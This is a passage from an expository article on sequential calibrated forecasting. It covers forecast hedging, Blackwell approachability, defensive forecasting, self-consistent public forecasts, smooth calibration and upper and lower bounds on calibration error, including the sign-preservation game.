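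Foster and Hart also describe a version that balances the cumulative errors instead of the average ones. The cumulative errors in the example are +1 at 0.25 and −1 at 0.5, so the forecaster would draw each value with probability one half. This version also works, but its long-run error is of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is much worse on a fine grid.

### Other ways to prove it

Hedging between neighbors is older than this procedure. Dean Foster used it in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*. He mentions there that he and Vohra had found an almost identical algorithm in 1991 but needed a very long proof. David Blackwell's 1956 theorem shortened the proof. The theorem is about repeated games in which each round produces a list of numbers instead of a single payoff, and one player wants to bring the average list into a target set. If the set is convex (it has no dents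 or holes), she can do so as long as she always has a random move whose expected result pulls the average back towards the set, whatever the opponent does.

Foster divides the range from 0 to 1 into $m$ equal intervals and lets the forecaster announce only their midpoints. For each interval, he takes the days on which its midpoint was announced and records how far the frequency of rain on those days lies above or below the interval, weighted by how often the midpoint was used. The forecaster aims to bring all these distances to zero, which would leave a calibration error of at most $\frac{1}{2m}$.

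If the frequency for some midpoint already lies in its interval, she announces that midpoint. If there is none, she finds two neighboring intervals where the lower one has an excess and the upper one a deficit, and draws between their midpoints. Suppose the intervals meet at 0.25. A rainy day raises the running total of the excess by 0.75 if she drew the lower midpoint, and cuts the running total of the deficit by 0.75 if she drew the upper one. A dry day changes them by 0.25 in the opposite directions. The right probabilities therefore cancel the two effects exactly. (The printed algorithm has the two forecasts shifted up by one interval, while the proof uses the correct pair.)

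Foster says that the randomization hides only the last digit of the forecast, because the two candidates are so close together. Nature may know, for example, that the forecast is either 41% or 42%, and the forecaster still stays calibrated as long as Nature doesn't know which.

*A Geometric Proof of Calibration* (2009) goes beyond yes/no events and applies Blackwell's theorem directly to any finite number of outcomes, such as rain, snow and sunshine. In *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*, Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010) showed how to convert any algorithm for approaching a target set into a no-regret algorithm, and back again. A no-regret algorithm makes repeated decisions and does almost as well on average as the best single decision would have done in hindsight. They used this conversion to derive what they describe as the first efficient algorithm for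 calibrated forecasting.

*An Easier Way to Calibrate* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1995; journal version 1999) uses the minimax theorem, as Hart did, but applies it to one day at a time. The forecaster begins by announcing each permitted forecast $K$ times. She then treats each day as a separate game in which her opponent, nature, tries to increase the same sum of squared errors, $X_T$, as much as possible. If she knew today's chance of rain, she could announce the closest permitted value, and the expected increase would be at most $\frac{1}{K+1} + \lambda^2$, where $\lambda$ is the largest possible rounding distance. By the minimax theorem, she can randomize her forecast so that the same bound holds even though she doesn't know the chance.

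A one-day game is small enough to solve by computer, so Fudenberg and Levine's proof, unlike Hart's, leads to a usable procedure. But they note that their analysis doesn't show what the strategy looks like. For yes/no events, Foster and Hart's random choice between two neighboring forecasts is an explicit way to limit the same sum.

Vovk and Shafer's forecaster must keep a gambler, called the sceptic, from becoming infinitely rich by betting on her forecasts, which is a stronger requirement than calibration. The sceptic starts with one dollar, and each day he announces a rule $S(p)$ that sets his stake for every forecast $p$ she might make. She then chooses a probability distribution from which her forecast $p_t$ will be drawn, and nature chooses the outcome $y_t$ without seeing the draw. The sceptic wins $S(p_t)(y_t - p_t)$ dollars, or loses money if that number is negative.

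This game covers many statistical tests at once, because the sceptic can divide his dollar among a list of betting strategies. He will become infinitely rich if any one of them would make him so on its own. Some of these tests check more than calibration, such as whether the frequencies converge as fast as probability theory requires.

The forecaster again relies on a one-day game. If she knew the chance of rain and announced it, the sceptic's expected winnings would be zero. By the minimax theorem, she can draw her forecast at random from a sufficiently fine list so that his expected winnings on day $n$ are at most $\varepsilon/2^n$, whatever the weather. His total expected winnings are then at most $\varepsilon$, and since he can never go into debt, the probability that he turns his dollar into a thousand is at most about one in a thousand. The list has to become finer as the daily bound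 shrinks, consistent with V'yugin's result that no fixed precision is enough for this guarantee.

The same game can describe forecast hedging, with a sceptic whose stake at each forecast equals the past error at that forecast. With the record above, he would bet 12.5 cents on rain if she announced 0.25 and 10 cents against rain if she announced 0.5. By drawing her forecast at random, she limits his expected winnings to 1.4 cents whether or not it rains. He can expect to win anything only because there is a gap between the two permitted forecasts.

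### Is this forecasting at all?

The hedging procedure uses only the number of days and rainy days for each forecast, so two histories with the same counts lead to the same draw, even if one of them ends with ten rainy days in a row. Foster and Hart accept that "forecasting" is a misnomer and suggest "backcasting", because the procedure keeps the past record calibrated instead of predicting tomorrow's weather. Vovk and Shafer similarly write that such probabilities might be better described as "descriptions of the past".

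Vovk and Shafer think this also affects what it means to call a process random. If a forecaster can make any sequence look as if it followed her probabilities, the claim that unknown probabilities govern the sequence has very little content. But if someone specifies all the probabilities before the first observation, the observations can refute the claim.

The objection is right about the procedure, and it makes calibration a poor test of what a forecaster knows, but the forecasts can still be useful. Foster and Hart give the example of a traveler who arrives in a strange city and wants to carry an umbrella only if the chance of rain is above 70%. If the local forecasts are calibrated, she can apply her rule without studying how the local forecaster uses numbers. They also describe a large online retailer whose sales forecasts were not calibrated, so the staff who placed the orders had learned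 to buy more than forecast. When the company switched to a more accurate and calibrated model, it lost money until the staff stopped ordering extra.

What a hedging forecaster can learn from the past also depends on how she sorts it. Suppose that rainy and dry days alternate and she keeps two separate tables, one for days after rain and one for days after a dry day, running the procedure with $N = 4$ on each. After a dry day it always rains, so once she has tried all five forecasts in that table, only 100% has an error of zero, and she will announce it from then on. She will settle on 0% in the other table in the same way. With a single table, the procedure cannot find this pattern.

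However, she has to choose the tables herself, and each additional table leaves fewer days in the others. Fudenberg and Levine note that forecasts can be calibrated for many such conditions at once, as long as the number of conditions does not grow too quickly with time. She still needs to know something about the weather to judge which conditions are worth tracking.

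## Staying calibrated when the forecast is known in advance

Randomizing no longer protects a forecaster once the public hears her forecast before acting. Economists first encountered this problem with a single public forecast. It seemed to create an infinite regress, because a forecaster who expects people to react adjusts her forecast, people then react to the adjusted forecast, and so on.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls from the same year, answered that a forecaster doesn't have to keep revising her forecast as people react. She can look for one that will still be correct after they have reacted to it. Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that Grunberg and Modigliani studied the market for a commodity. Suppliers hear a predicted price $P$ and adjust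 their plans, and the actual price becomes $R(P)$. If $R$ is bounded and continuous, then $R(P) = P$ for some $P$. By the same argument, a response function without jumps for a single probability must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the resulting probability. Both 1954 papers relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers forecasts of several quantities at once.

Suppose the chance that a hospital will be overcrowded is $f(p) = 0.9 - 0.6p$ when the forecast is $p$. If the forecaster announces 90%, people stay at home and the chance falls to 36%. If she then announces 36%, it rises to 68.4%, and announcing each new chance in turn gives 49.0% and then 60.6%. She can instead solve $p = 0.9 - 0.6p$, which gives $p = 0.9/1.6$, or 56.25%, the forecast that is correct once announced.

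In this example the corrected forecasts approach 56.25%, because each correction leaves 60% of the previous gap. But with $f(p) = 1 - p$, a forecaster who starts at 90% will alternate between 90% and 10% forever, even though 50% is self-consistent. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani complained that the philosopher Roger Buck had misread their theorem as a claim that the forecaster eventually catches up with the public. They had proved only that a correct forecast exists.

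She can solve the equation for it only if she knows the response function, and Palacio-Vera points out that this includes knowing how far people will believe her. If the public reacts only half as strongly, so that $f(p) = 0.9 - 0.3p$, the self-consistent forecast is about 69%. Announcing 56.25% would then lead to overcrowding 73% of the time.

### A response that jumps

Suppose the city also closes its restaurants whenever the forecast is at least 50%, and that this cuts the chance of overcrowding by another 30 percentage points:

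$$f(p) = \begin{cases} 0.9 - 0.6p & \text{if } p < 0.5,\\ 0.6 - 0.6p & \text{if } p \ge 0.5. \end{cases}$$

The chance of overcrowding is more than 60% if she forecasts below 50%, and at most 30% if she forecasts 50% or more. No forecast is therefore self-consistent. Her best single forecast is just under 50%, which is wrong by slightly more than 10 points.

Votes come in whole numbers, so an election result responds to a poll in jumps rather than continuously. But if no jump is larger than one percentage point, some forecast will be wrong by at most one point, because the response must either meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast, or jump across it. Continuity is a substantial assumption in economics too. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of a whole exchange economy under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public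 prediction may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

A forecaster who makes a new forecast every day can also announce 49.9% on two days out of three and 50% on the third. The hospital will be overcrowded on about 60% of the days with the lower forecast and 30% of the others, or about 50% of all days. Each forecast is wrong if judged separately, but the two are almost identical, and taken together they nearly match the overall rate.

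### Smooth calibration

Foster and Hart call the ordinary calibration error "overly fastidious" because it scores nearly identical forecasts separately. In their example, a forecaster gives a 30.01% chance of rain on 200 days, of which 10 are rainy, and a 29.99% chance on another 100 days, of which 80 are rainy. Her ordinary calibration error is about 0.33. Yet she forecast roughly 30% on all 300 days, and it rained on exactly 30% of them (90 days).

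Smooth calibration pools these days. A weight $\Lambda(p', p)$ between 0 and 1 determines how much a day with forecast $p'$ counts when the forecast under examination is $p$. A common choice is the tent function, whose graph looks like a tent with its peak at $p$:

$$\Lambda(p', p) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|p' - p|}{\delta}\right).$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ and $p = 0.5$, a day with a forecast of 0.5 counts fully, one with 0.52 counts 80%, and one with 0.6 doesn't count at all. For each round $t$, the weighted averages of the outcomes and forecasts are

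$$\bar{y}_t^{\Lambda} = \frac{\sum_{s} \Lambda(p_s, p_t)\, y_s}{\sum_{s} \Lambda(p_s, p_t)}, \qquad \bar{p}_t^{\Lambda} = \frac{\sum_{s} \Lambda(p_s, p_t)\, p_s}{\sum_{s} \Lambda(p_s, p_t)},$$

where $s$ runs from 1 to $T$. The smooth calibration error is the average distance between them:

$$K_T^{\Lambda} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl|\bar{y}_t^{\Lambda} - \bar{p}_t^{\Lambda}\bigr|.$$

If only identical forecasts count, this is the ordinary error $K_T$.

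Consider again the nature that makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. A forecaster alternates between 0.501 and 0.499, so it is dry after every 0.501 and rainy after every 0.499. Her ordinary error is 0.501. With $\delta = 0.1$, each of the two forecasts counts 98% when the other is under examination, so their errors of $-0.501$ and $+0.501$ nearly cancel. What remains is

$$K_T^{\Lambda} = \frac{0.501 \times (1 - 0.98)}{1.98} \approx 0.005.$$

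The error depends on the width of the tent. With $\delta = 0.002$, the two forecasts would no longer be pooled, and the error would return to 0.501. She could then move them closer together, but to do so she would have to know how finely someone will examine her record. Foster and Hart therefore limit how steeply the weight can change with the forecast. For the tent function, the steepest slope is $1/\delta$.

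### A deterministic procedure

Alternating between 0.499 and 0.501 works against this nature but fails if it rains every day. Foster and Hart prove that a deterministic procedure can protect the forecaster against every nature. For any error $\varepsilon$ and any limit on the slope, they construct a procedure and a number of rounds $T_0$ such that, against every nature, $K_T^{\Lambda} \le \varepsilon$ for every $T > T_0$ and every permitted weight. The procedure remembers only a fixed number of recent rounds. Because it is deterministic, the guarantee holds even if the forecasts are leaked.

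Their 2018 proof is long, but Foster and Hart found a much simpler one in 2021. For yes/no events, it needs little more than the table of past errors that the hedging forecaster already keeps. The difference is that each forecast now belongs partly to two neighboring bins. With bins centered on 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, a forecast of 0.3 belongs 80% to the bin at 0.25 and 20% to the bin at 0.5. Write $w_i(p)$ for the share of forecast $p$ that goes into bin $i$. After each round, bin $i$ receives its share of the error $y_t - p_t$, and $G_i$ is the total it has received so far. The past error near any forecast $p$ is then

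$$S(p) = \sum_i w_i(p)\, G_i.$$

The forecaster proceeds as follows.

1. If $S(1) \ge 0$, she announces 1.
2. Otherwise, if $S(0) \le 0$, she announces 0.
3. Otherwise $S$ is positive at 0 and negative at 1, and since it has no jumps, it equals zero somewhere in between. She announces a value where it does.

In the 34-day record used to illustrate forecast hedging, the cumulative errors at the five forecasts were $+1$, $+1$, $-1$, $-1$ and $-1$. $S$ falls in a straight line from $+1$ at 0.25 to $-1$ at 0.5, so it is zero at 0.375. The forecaster announces 0.375 instead of drawing 0.25 or 0.5 at random, and half of the day's error goes into each of those two bins.

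| Bin | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Total size of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before day 35 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 5 |
| After rain | +1 | +1.3125 | −0.6875 | −1 | −1 | 5 |
| After a dry day | +1 | +0.8125 | −1.1875 | −1 | −1 | 5 |

The total is the same after either outcome, so it doesn't matter that nature knew the forecast.

The total can grow on other days, but only slowly. To see this, add up the squares, $Q_t = \sum_i G_i^2$. In round $t$ they change by

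$$Q_t - Q_{t-1} = 2\,S(p_t)\,(y_t - p_t) + (y_t - p_t)^2 \sum_i w_i(p_t)^2.$$

The first term is never positive. It is zero if $S(p_t) = 0$. If she announced 1, then $S(1) \ge 0$ and $y_t - 1 \le 0$, and the same reasoning works for 0 with the signs reversed. The second term is at most 1, so $Q_T \le T$. With $I$ bins, the sum of the absolute errors is then at most $\sqrt{I\,T}$. Dividing by $T$ gives an average of at most $\sqrt{I/T}$, which goes to zero.

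This proof uses a fixed-point argument, as Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon did in 1954. They applied theirs to the public's reaction, which had to be continuous and known to the forecaster. This proof applies it to $S$, a continuous function that the forecaster builds from her own record, so the public may react with jumps, change its behavior daily or try to make her fail.

Foster and Hart call a forecaster *continuously calibrated* if the average binned error goes to zero for every system of bins whose shares change continuously with the forecast. A single procedure achieves this with an infinite list of bins, so she no longer needs to know how finely others will examine her record. When there are more than two possible outcomes, she needs Brouwer's theorem to find the forecast, which can take much more computation than the linear programming used in the randomized procedures. Foster and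 Hart link this task to a class of fixed-point problems that researchers believe no algorithm can solve in polynomial time.

### Defensive forecasting and weak calibration

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer proposed the three-step search in 2005 under the name *defensive forecasting*. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) presents it as a general recipe. The forecaster chooses how to score the forecasts, summarizes the past errors in a function $S$, and announces a forecast for which no outcome can push the errors further in the same direction. A binary search finds the zero of $S$ by repeatedly halving the interval that must contain it.

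The result is only as good as the chosen score. Perdomo and Recht begin with a forecaster who wants her average forecast to match the overall frequency of rain. She announces 0% on the first day and then repeats the last outcome, with 100% after rain and 0% after a dry day. After $T$ days, her average differs from the frequency by at most $1/T$. But if nature sees each forecast and does the opposite, she announces 0%, 100%, 0%, 100% while the days are rainy, dry, rainy, dry. Her average matches the frequency after every even number of days, although she is completely wrong every day.

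For calibration, the score has to compare forecasts with outcomes separately in each part of the range. Kakade and Foster's *weak calibration*, from 2004, does this with test functions. A test $w(p)$ gives each forecast a weight that changes gradually with $p$, and the forecaster passes if

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w(p_t)\,(y_t - p_t)$$

goes to zero. A test could, for example, give most weight to forecasts near 70%. Foster and Hart showed in 2018 that weak and smooth calibration are essentially equivalent. Defensive forecasting can pass all tests with a limited slope at once by using

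$$S_t(p) = \sum_{s=1}^{t-1} k(p, p_s)\,(y_s - p_s),$$

where $k(p, p_s)$ measures how similar two forecasts are. Perdomo and Recht give Vovk's formula for a suitable $k$, so the forecaster doesn't have to keep a table of bins.

She can also recover ordinary calibration by rounding the result at random. If the permitted forecasts are multiples of 5% and the search gives 89%, she announces 90% with probability 0.8 and 85% with probability 0.2. (The printed rule swaps these two probabilities, but the proof uses the correct ones.) Even if she publishes the 89% beforehand, her rounded forecasts are still calibrated in the ordinary sense, up to the rounding error, provided that nature doesn't see how she rounds.

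### Why the forecasts become self-consistent

Now suppose the public follows a fixed, continuous response function that the forecaster doesn't know. If she is smoothly calibrated, almost all her forecasts must eventually be close to self-consistent. Foster and Hart prove this as part of a result about repeated games, and the same steps work for a single response function $f$.

Let $M$ be the steepest slope of $f$, and use a tent of width $\delta$. For each round $t$, let $\bar{f}_t^{\Lambda}$ be the weighted average of the probabilities $f(p_s)$, with the same weights as before. The gap $|f(p_t) - p_t|$ is then at most the sum of four smaller gaps:

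$$|f(p_t) - \bar{f}_t^{\Lambda}| + |\bar{f}_t^{\Lambda} - \bar{y}_t^{\Lambda}| + |\bar{y}_t^{\Lambda} - \bar{p}_t^{\Lambda}| + |\bar{p}_t^{\Lambda} - p_t|.$$

The last gap is at most $\delta$, because only forecasts within $\delta$ of $p_t$ have any weight. For the same reason, the first is at most $M\delta$. The third has an average of at most $\varepsilon$ by smooth calibration. The second measures luck, that is, how far the outcomes differ from their probabilities, and by the law of large numbers its average falls below any $\eta > 0$ after enough rounds. Therefore

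$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |f(p_t) - p_t| \le \varepsilon + \eta + (1 + M)\,\delta.$$

If this average is small, the gap can't be large in many rounds. With $f(p) = 0.9 - 0.6p$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the last term is 0.0016. If $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ add up to 0.0004, the average gap is at most 0.002, so the gap exceeds 0.04 in at most 5% of rounds. The gap is 1.6 times her forecast's distance from 56.25%, so in at least 95% of rounds she announces a forecast between 53.75% and 58.75%, although she has never estimated $f$.

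This works only if the response function stays the same. Even then, she can take a long time to get close to a self-consistent forecast if $f$ comes close to the diagonal somewhere without meeting it, because the forecasts there are nearly correct. If there are several self-consistent forecasts, the argument doesn't establish which one she will approach.

When the city closes its restaurants at 50%, no forecast is self-consistent, but smooth calibration still determines where her forecasts fall in the long run. Forecasts well below 50% are all too low by at least 10 points, and those well above are all too high by more than 20 points. Pooling can't cancel these errors, so almost all her forecasts must be close to 50%. For the errors there to cancel, about two thirds of those forecasts must be below 50% and one third at 50% or above.

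Perdomo uses this to answer the question left open in 1954 of how to find a correct public forecast efficiently. His forecaster runs an online procedure on $n$ people, whose outcomes may depend on their personal features and on the forecasts they receive, and saves the rule she used for each person. For every new person, she picks a saved rule at random and announces its forecast. For any finite list of tests that change continuously with the forecast, the expected errors are, with high probability, of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. This holds even if people's responses jump as the forecast changes, and even if people see the forecast before they act. In the restaurant example, about two thirds of the saved rules would give a forecast just under 50%.

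### What the user loses

Smooth calibration can be useless to someone who acts on a sharp threshold. Suppose a traveler takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50%, and it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. If the forecaster alternates between 50.1% and 49.9%, the traveler carries an umbrella only on dry days and gets wet whenever it rains. Rounding the forecasts first wouldn't protect her, because rounding only moves the threshold, and the rain could then depend on the new one.

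A traveler who changes her behavior gradually does much better. Suppose she never takes the umbrella when the forecast is 45%, always takes it at 55%, and in between takes it with a probability that rises steadily. She then takes it 51% of the time at 50.1% and 49% of the time at 49.9%. She makes the right choice on 49% of days, close to the 50% she would expect if the forecasts were true probabilities.

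Perdomo and Recht prove a general version of this. Let $u(p, y)$ be the user's payoff when the forecast is $p$ and the outcome is $y$. If the difference $u(p, 1) - u(p, 0)$ changes continuously with $p$, a suitable defensive forecaster can ensure that the user's average payoff approaches what she would get if each outcome were a coin toss with the announced probability. For the traveler with a sharp threshold, this difference jumps at 50%, so the result doesn't apply.

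Foster and Hart argue that a user near her threshold loses little in practice by choosing at random, because she should be almost indifferent between the two actions. Choosing at random also lets her compare what happens after each action. This is convincing for umbrellas, but some decisions can't be made gradually. If a law requires the city to close its restaurants at 50%, it can't close them with a probability that rises from 0 to 1 between 45% and 55%. The chance of overcrowding will then be about 60% after a forecast of 49.9%, and anyone who relies on that forecast will underestimate the risk by about 10 points.

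### Forecasting an interval

Gupta and Ramdas keep the ordinary calibration error but let the forecaster announce two neighboring values, such as 45% and 55%, or equivalently the interval between them. The value closer to the outcome counts as her forecast, so her forecast is recorded as 55% if it rains and 45% if it is dry. The interval has to be narrow, because otherwise she could say "0% to 100%" every day and always be right.

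Her procedure follows Dean Foster's randomized one, with the midpoints of $m$ equal intervals as forecasts. When Foster's forecaster would draw at random between two neighboring midpoints, she announces both. Rain then counts toward the upper value, which has had too few rainy days, and a dry day counts toward the lower value, which has had too few dry ones. Either outcome helps calibration, so she doesn't need to draw at random or hide anything.

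After $T$ rounds, her calibration error is at most

$$\frac{1}{2m} + \frac{m}{T}.$$

With ten midpoints and 1,000 days, this is 0.06, of which 0.05 comes from the width of the intervals. The rest shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, whereas Gupta and Ramdas prove that in the usual game nature can keep it of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, even if the forecaster randomizes.

Suppose it rains whenever the lower end of her forecast is below 50%. She first tries each of the ten midpoints once, then alternates between "45% to 55%", which is followed by rain, and "55%", which is followed by a dry day. Both forecasts count as 55%, so the frequency of rain recorded for 55% stays close to 50%. After 1,000 days her calibration error is 0.057, just within the bound.

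Gupta and Ramdas think a narrow interval is almost as useful to a layperson as a single number. They compare its two ends to the slightly different prices at which a bookmaker buys and sells the same bet. But in this example it always rains after "45% to 55%" and never after "55%". The scoring rule combines these two forecasts, as smooth calibration combines 49.9% and 50.1%, so a user who treats the two forecasts differently has the same problem as the traveler with a sharp threshold.

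## How many rounds calibration takes

A long-run guarantee is of little use to someone who will make only a few hundred forecasts. Hart's minimax proof shows that $N^3$ rounds are enough for an expected calibration error of $1/N$, so 1,000 rounds are enough for 10% and 1,000,000 for 1%. At one forecast a day, 1,000 rounds take less than three years and 1,000,000 take more than 2,700 years.

The bounds below are for the cumulative error $T \cdot K_T$. Setting $N = T^{1/3}$ in Hart's result gives a cumulative error of at most $T^{2/3}$. An upper bound means that some procedure can guarantee an error no larger than the bound, and a lower bound means that nature can force at least that much error on every procedure. A bound "of order" $T^{2/3}$ may also include a constant factor. The bounds for ordinary calibration assume that nature doesn't see the drawn forecast before choosing the outcome,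 since it could otherwise use the 50% rule to force an error of at least $T/2$.

For two decades, the best upper bound on ordinary calibration error was $T^{2/3}$ and the best lower bound was $\sqrt{T}$. *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (Qiao and Valiant, 2020) raised the lower bound, and Dagan and colleagues later improved both. Two 2026 papers build on Dagan and colleagues' upper bound. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) makes the procedure computable in polynomial time, and *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) calculates an explicit exponent.

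Smooth calibration is easier to achieve. Qiao and Zheng (2024), in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*, proved an upper bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ on smooth calibration error. They also studied the *calibration distance*, the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated in hindsight. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) gave a simple procedure for keeping this distance small in *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration*. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, showed that the $\sqrt{T}$ order for smooth calibration cannot be improved.

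The last column of the table ignores any constant that the bound does not state.

| Measure | Cumulative error | Authors | Year | At $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | at most $T^{2/3}$ | Foster and Vohra | 1998 | 10,000 |
| Ordinary | at least $\sqrt{T}$ | (fair coin flips) | – | 1,000 |
| Ordinary | at least $T^{0.528}$ | Qiao and Valiant | 2020 | 1,472 |
| Ordinary | at least $T^{0.54389}$ | Dagan and colleagues | 2024 | 1,834 |
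| Ordinary | at most $T^{2/3-\eta}$, with $\eta > 0$ unspecified | Dagan and colleagues | 2024 | – |
| Ordinary | at most $T^{2/3-\eta}$, in polynomial time | Zhang | 2026 | – |
| Ordinary | at most $T^{0.662942288}$ | Dai and Fishelson | 2026 | 9,498 |
| Smooth | at least $T^{1/3}$ | Qiao and Zheng | 2024 | 100 |
| Smooth | at most $\sqrt{T}$ | Qiao and Zheng | 2024 | 1,000 |
| Distance | at most $2\sqrt{T} + 1$ | Arunachaleswaran and colleagues | 2024 | 2,001 |
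| Smooth | at least $\frac{9}{155}\sqrt{T}$ | Ji and Gu | 2026 | 58 |

### Balancing the grid against luck

The exponent 2/3 comes from a trade-off in how many forecast values to permit. With $N$ evenly spaced values, rounding adds at most $T/(2N)$ to the calibration error, and chance adds at most $\frac12\sqrt{NT}$. For a million rounds, these bounds compare as follows.

| Permitted forecasts | Rounding | Luck | Total |
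|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 | 1,581 | 51,581 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 15,811 | 16,311 |

With 10 values, most of the error comes from rounding. With 1,000 values, the forecaster uses each one too rarely for chance errors to average out. The two kinds of error are equal at $N = T^{1/3}$, where they add up to $T^{2/3}$. The best choice here is about 159 values, but that lowers the total only to about 9,450.

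### What nature can force

Suppose a fair coin toss decides each day whether it rains. Over $T$ days, a forecaster who always says 50% will expect $T/2$ rainy days and be off by about $0.4\sqrt{T}$ on average, or 400 days in a million. Knowing that the coin is fair doesn't help her, and no procedure can guarantee an error of smaller order than $\sqrt{T}$.

To force a larger error, nature has to make the forecaster use many different forecasts. It could divide the million days into 100 periods of 10,000 days, with a 1% chance of rain in the first period, 2% in the second, and so on up to 100%. If she always announces the true chance, she makes a separate error in almost every period, and these add up to about 3,100. But Qiao and Valiant point out that she can do better by ignoring what she knows. If she announces the average chance, 50.5%, every day, her error is about 330.

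Nature can stop her from doing this by abandoning its plan early. After 250,000 days, her forecasts of 50.5% imply 126,250 rainy days, but there have been about 32,500. If nature makes every remaining day dry, she can never reduce this error of about 93,750, because each further forecast of 50.5% adds to it. Qiao and Valiant prove that by stopping early, nature can always preserve at least half of her largest error so far.

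She can also offset an old error with a forecast that she knows is wrong. Suppose it has rained too rarely on the days when she said 50%, and the chance of rain is now 75%. She can keep saying 50% until it has rained on half of those days. Nature can prevent this by "sidestepping". If it has rained too rarely at 50%, nature sets the chance of rain to 25%, and if it has rained too often, to 75%. Saying 50% again would then make the old error worse.

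Nature can repeat this with smaller and smaller steps, but after about 20 steps the chances it can still choose lie within a millionth of each other. The forecaster can then use a single forecast for the rest of the game, adding almost nothing to her calibration error. To force her to use more forecasts, nature has to return to chances that let her cancel some of her earlier errors. How long calibration takes therefore depends on how many errors nature can keep her from canceling.

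### The sign-preservation game

Qiao and Valiant study this problem as a game played on a row of cells, each standing for a chance of rain, increasing from left to right. The pointer, who acts for nature, chooses an empty cell, which corresponds to a long run of days with that chance of rain. The labeler, who acts for the forecaster, then marks the cell with a plus if it rained more often than she forecast, or a minus if it rained less often.

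If the pointer later chooses a cell to the left of a plus, the plus disappears, because the lower chance of rain lets the forecaster offset that error. Likewise, a minus disappears when the pointer chooses a cell to its right. The pointer may stop at any time and tries to finish with as many signs as possible. A game with seven cells could go like this.

| Move | Cell chosen | Sign | Board afterwards |
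|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | + | `. . . + . . .` |
| 2 | 6 | − | `. . . + . − .` |
| 3 | 5 | + | `. . . + + − .` |
| 4 | 2 | − | `. − . . . − .` |
| 5 | 7 | + | `. . . . . . +` |

In the first three moves, the pointer moves to the right after a plus and to the left after a minus, as in a binary search, so all three signs survive. After that, choosing any empty cell would remove at least one sign. Move 4 removes both pluses, and move 5 removes both minuses. Stopping after move 3 would have preserved more signs.

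A binary search preserves every sign but allows only 8 moves on a board with 255 cells. Qiao and Valiant therefore nest boards inside one another. If each of the 255 cells is itself a board of 255 cells, the pointer can make 64 moves and at least 36 signs survive, because all 8 survive on the last small board it visits and at least 4 survive on each of the other seven. Each further level multiplies the number of cells by 255, moves by 8 and surviving signs by at least 4.5. This is enough to force a calibration error of order $T^{0.528}$.

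The pointer in this strategy depends on the signs, so nature has to react to the forecaster's errors. Dagan and colleagues found a better strategy that chooses cells at random, regardless of the signs. With it, nature can draw every day's weather before the first day and still force an error of order $T^{0.54389}$. The same random process works against every forecaster, even one who knows the process. Ordinary calibration is therefore slower than $\sqrt{T}$ even when outcomes don't react to the forecasts.

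### Getting below two thirds

Dagan and colleagues also changed the game so that the pointer can choose a cell again once its sign has disappeared. They proved that the result of this version determines whether forecasters can improve on an error of order $T^{2/3}$. If the pointer could always keep a fixed fraction of $n$ signs after $n$ moves on $n$ cells, nature could force an error of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. If the labeler can limit the number of surviving signs to order $n^{1-\varepsilon}$, some forecaster can guarantee an error of order $T^{2/3 - \varepsilon/18}$.

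They then found a strategy that lets the labeler do this. It divides the board in half, divides each half again, and so on. If the pointer keeps switching between the halves, each move on the left removes the pluses on the right, and each move on the right removes the minuses on the left. If the pointer instead finishes with the left half before moving to the right, it avoids most of these removals, but its first move on the right still removes every minus on the left, and the labeler then uses more minuses and fewer pluses on the right. In both cases, fewer signs survive than if the two halves were separate games. Repeating this reduction at every division gives the factor $n^{-\varepsilon}$.

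The forecaster uses this strategy to decide which errors to make. As in Hart's proof, she may assume that she knows today's chance of rain. If repeating an old forecast would reduce a large error it caused, she repeats it. Otherwise she announces a value slightly below today's chance if the labeler's sign is a plus, or slightly above it if the sign is a minus. This deliberately adds a small error, but one she is more likely to be able to offset later. As a result, she uses fewer different forecasts, which reduces the error from luck.

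But she doesn't know today's chance, and the minimax theorem only shows that a suitable strategy exists. Zhang replaces the true chance with an estimate and uses Blackwell's method to correct for the difference between the estimates and the actual weather. The computation takes on the order of $T^{7/2}\log T$ steps. Ignoring constants, a million rounds would need about $2 \times 10^{22}$ steps, or more than 600,000 years at a billion steps per second. With forecast hedging, she only has to look through a table of about 100 past errors each day.

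Dai and Fishelson simplified the labeler's strategy enough to search for its best settings by computer. They obtained $\varepsilon \approx 0.0343$ and also improved the conversion from the game to forecasting, which gives

$$\frac23 - \frac{\varepsilon}{9 + 6\varepsilon} < 0.662942288.$$

The best settings in their search would lower this exponent by less than $10^{-8}$, so a noticeably better result probably needs a new strategy or a sharper proof. The true exponent for ordinary calibration is between about 0.544 and 0.663.

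### Why smooth calibration is faster

Qiao and Zheng measure the smooth error with the tests used for weak calibration, but without dividing by $T$, as do Ji and Gu. The error is the largest value of $\sum_t w(p_t)(y_t - p_t)$ over all tests $w$ with values between −1 and 1 and a slope of at most 1.

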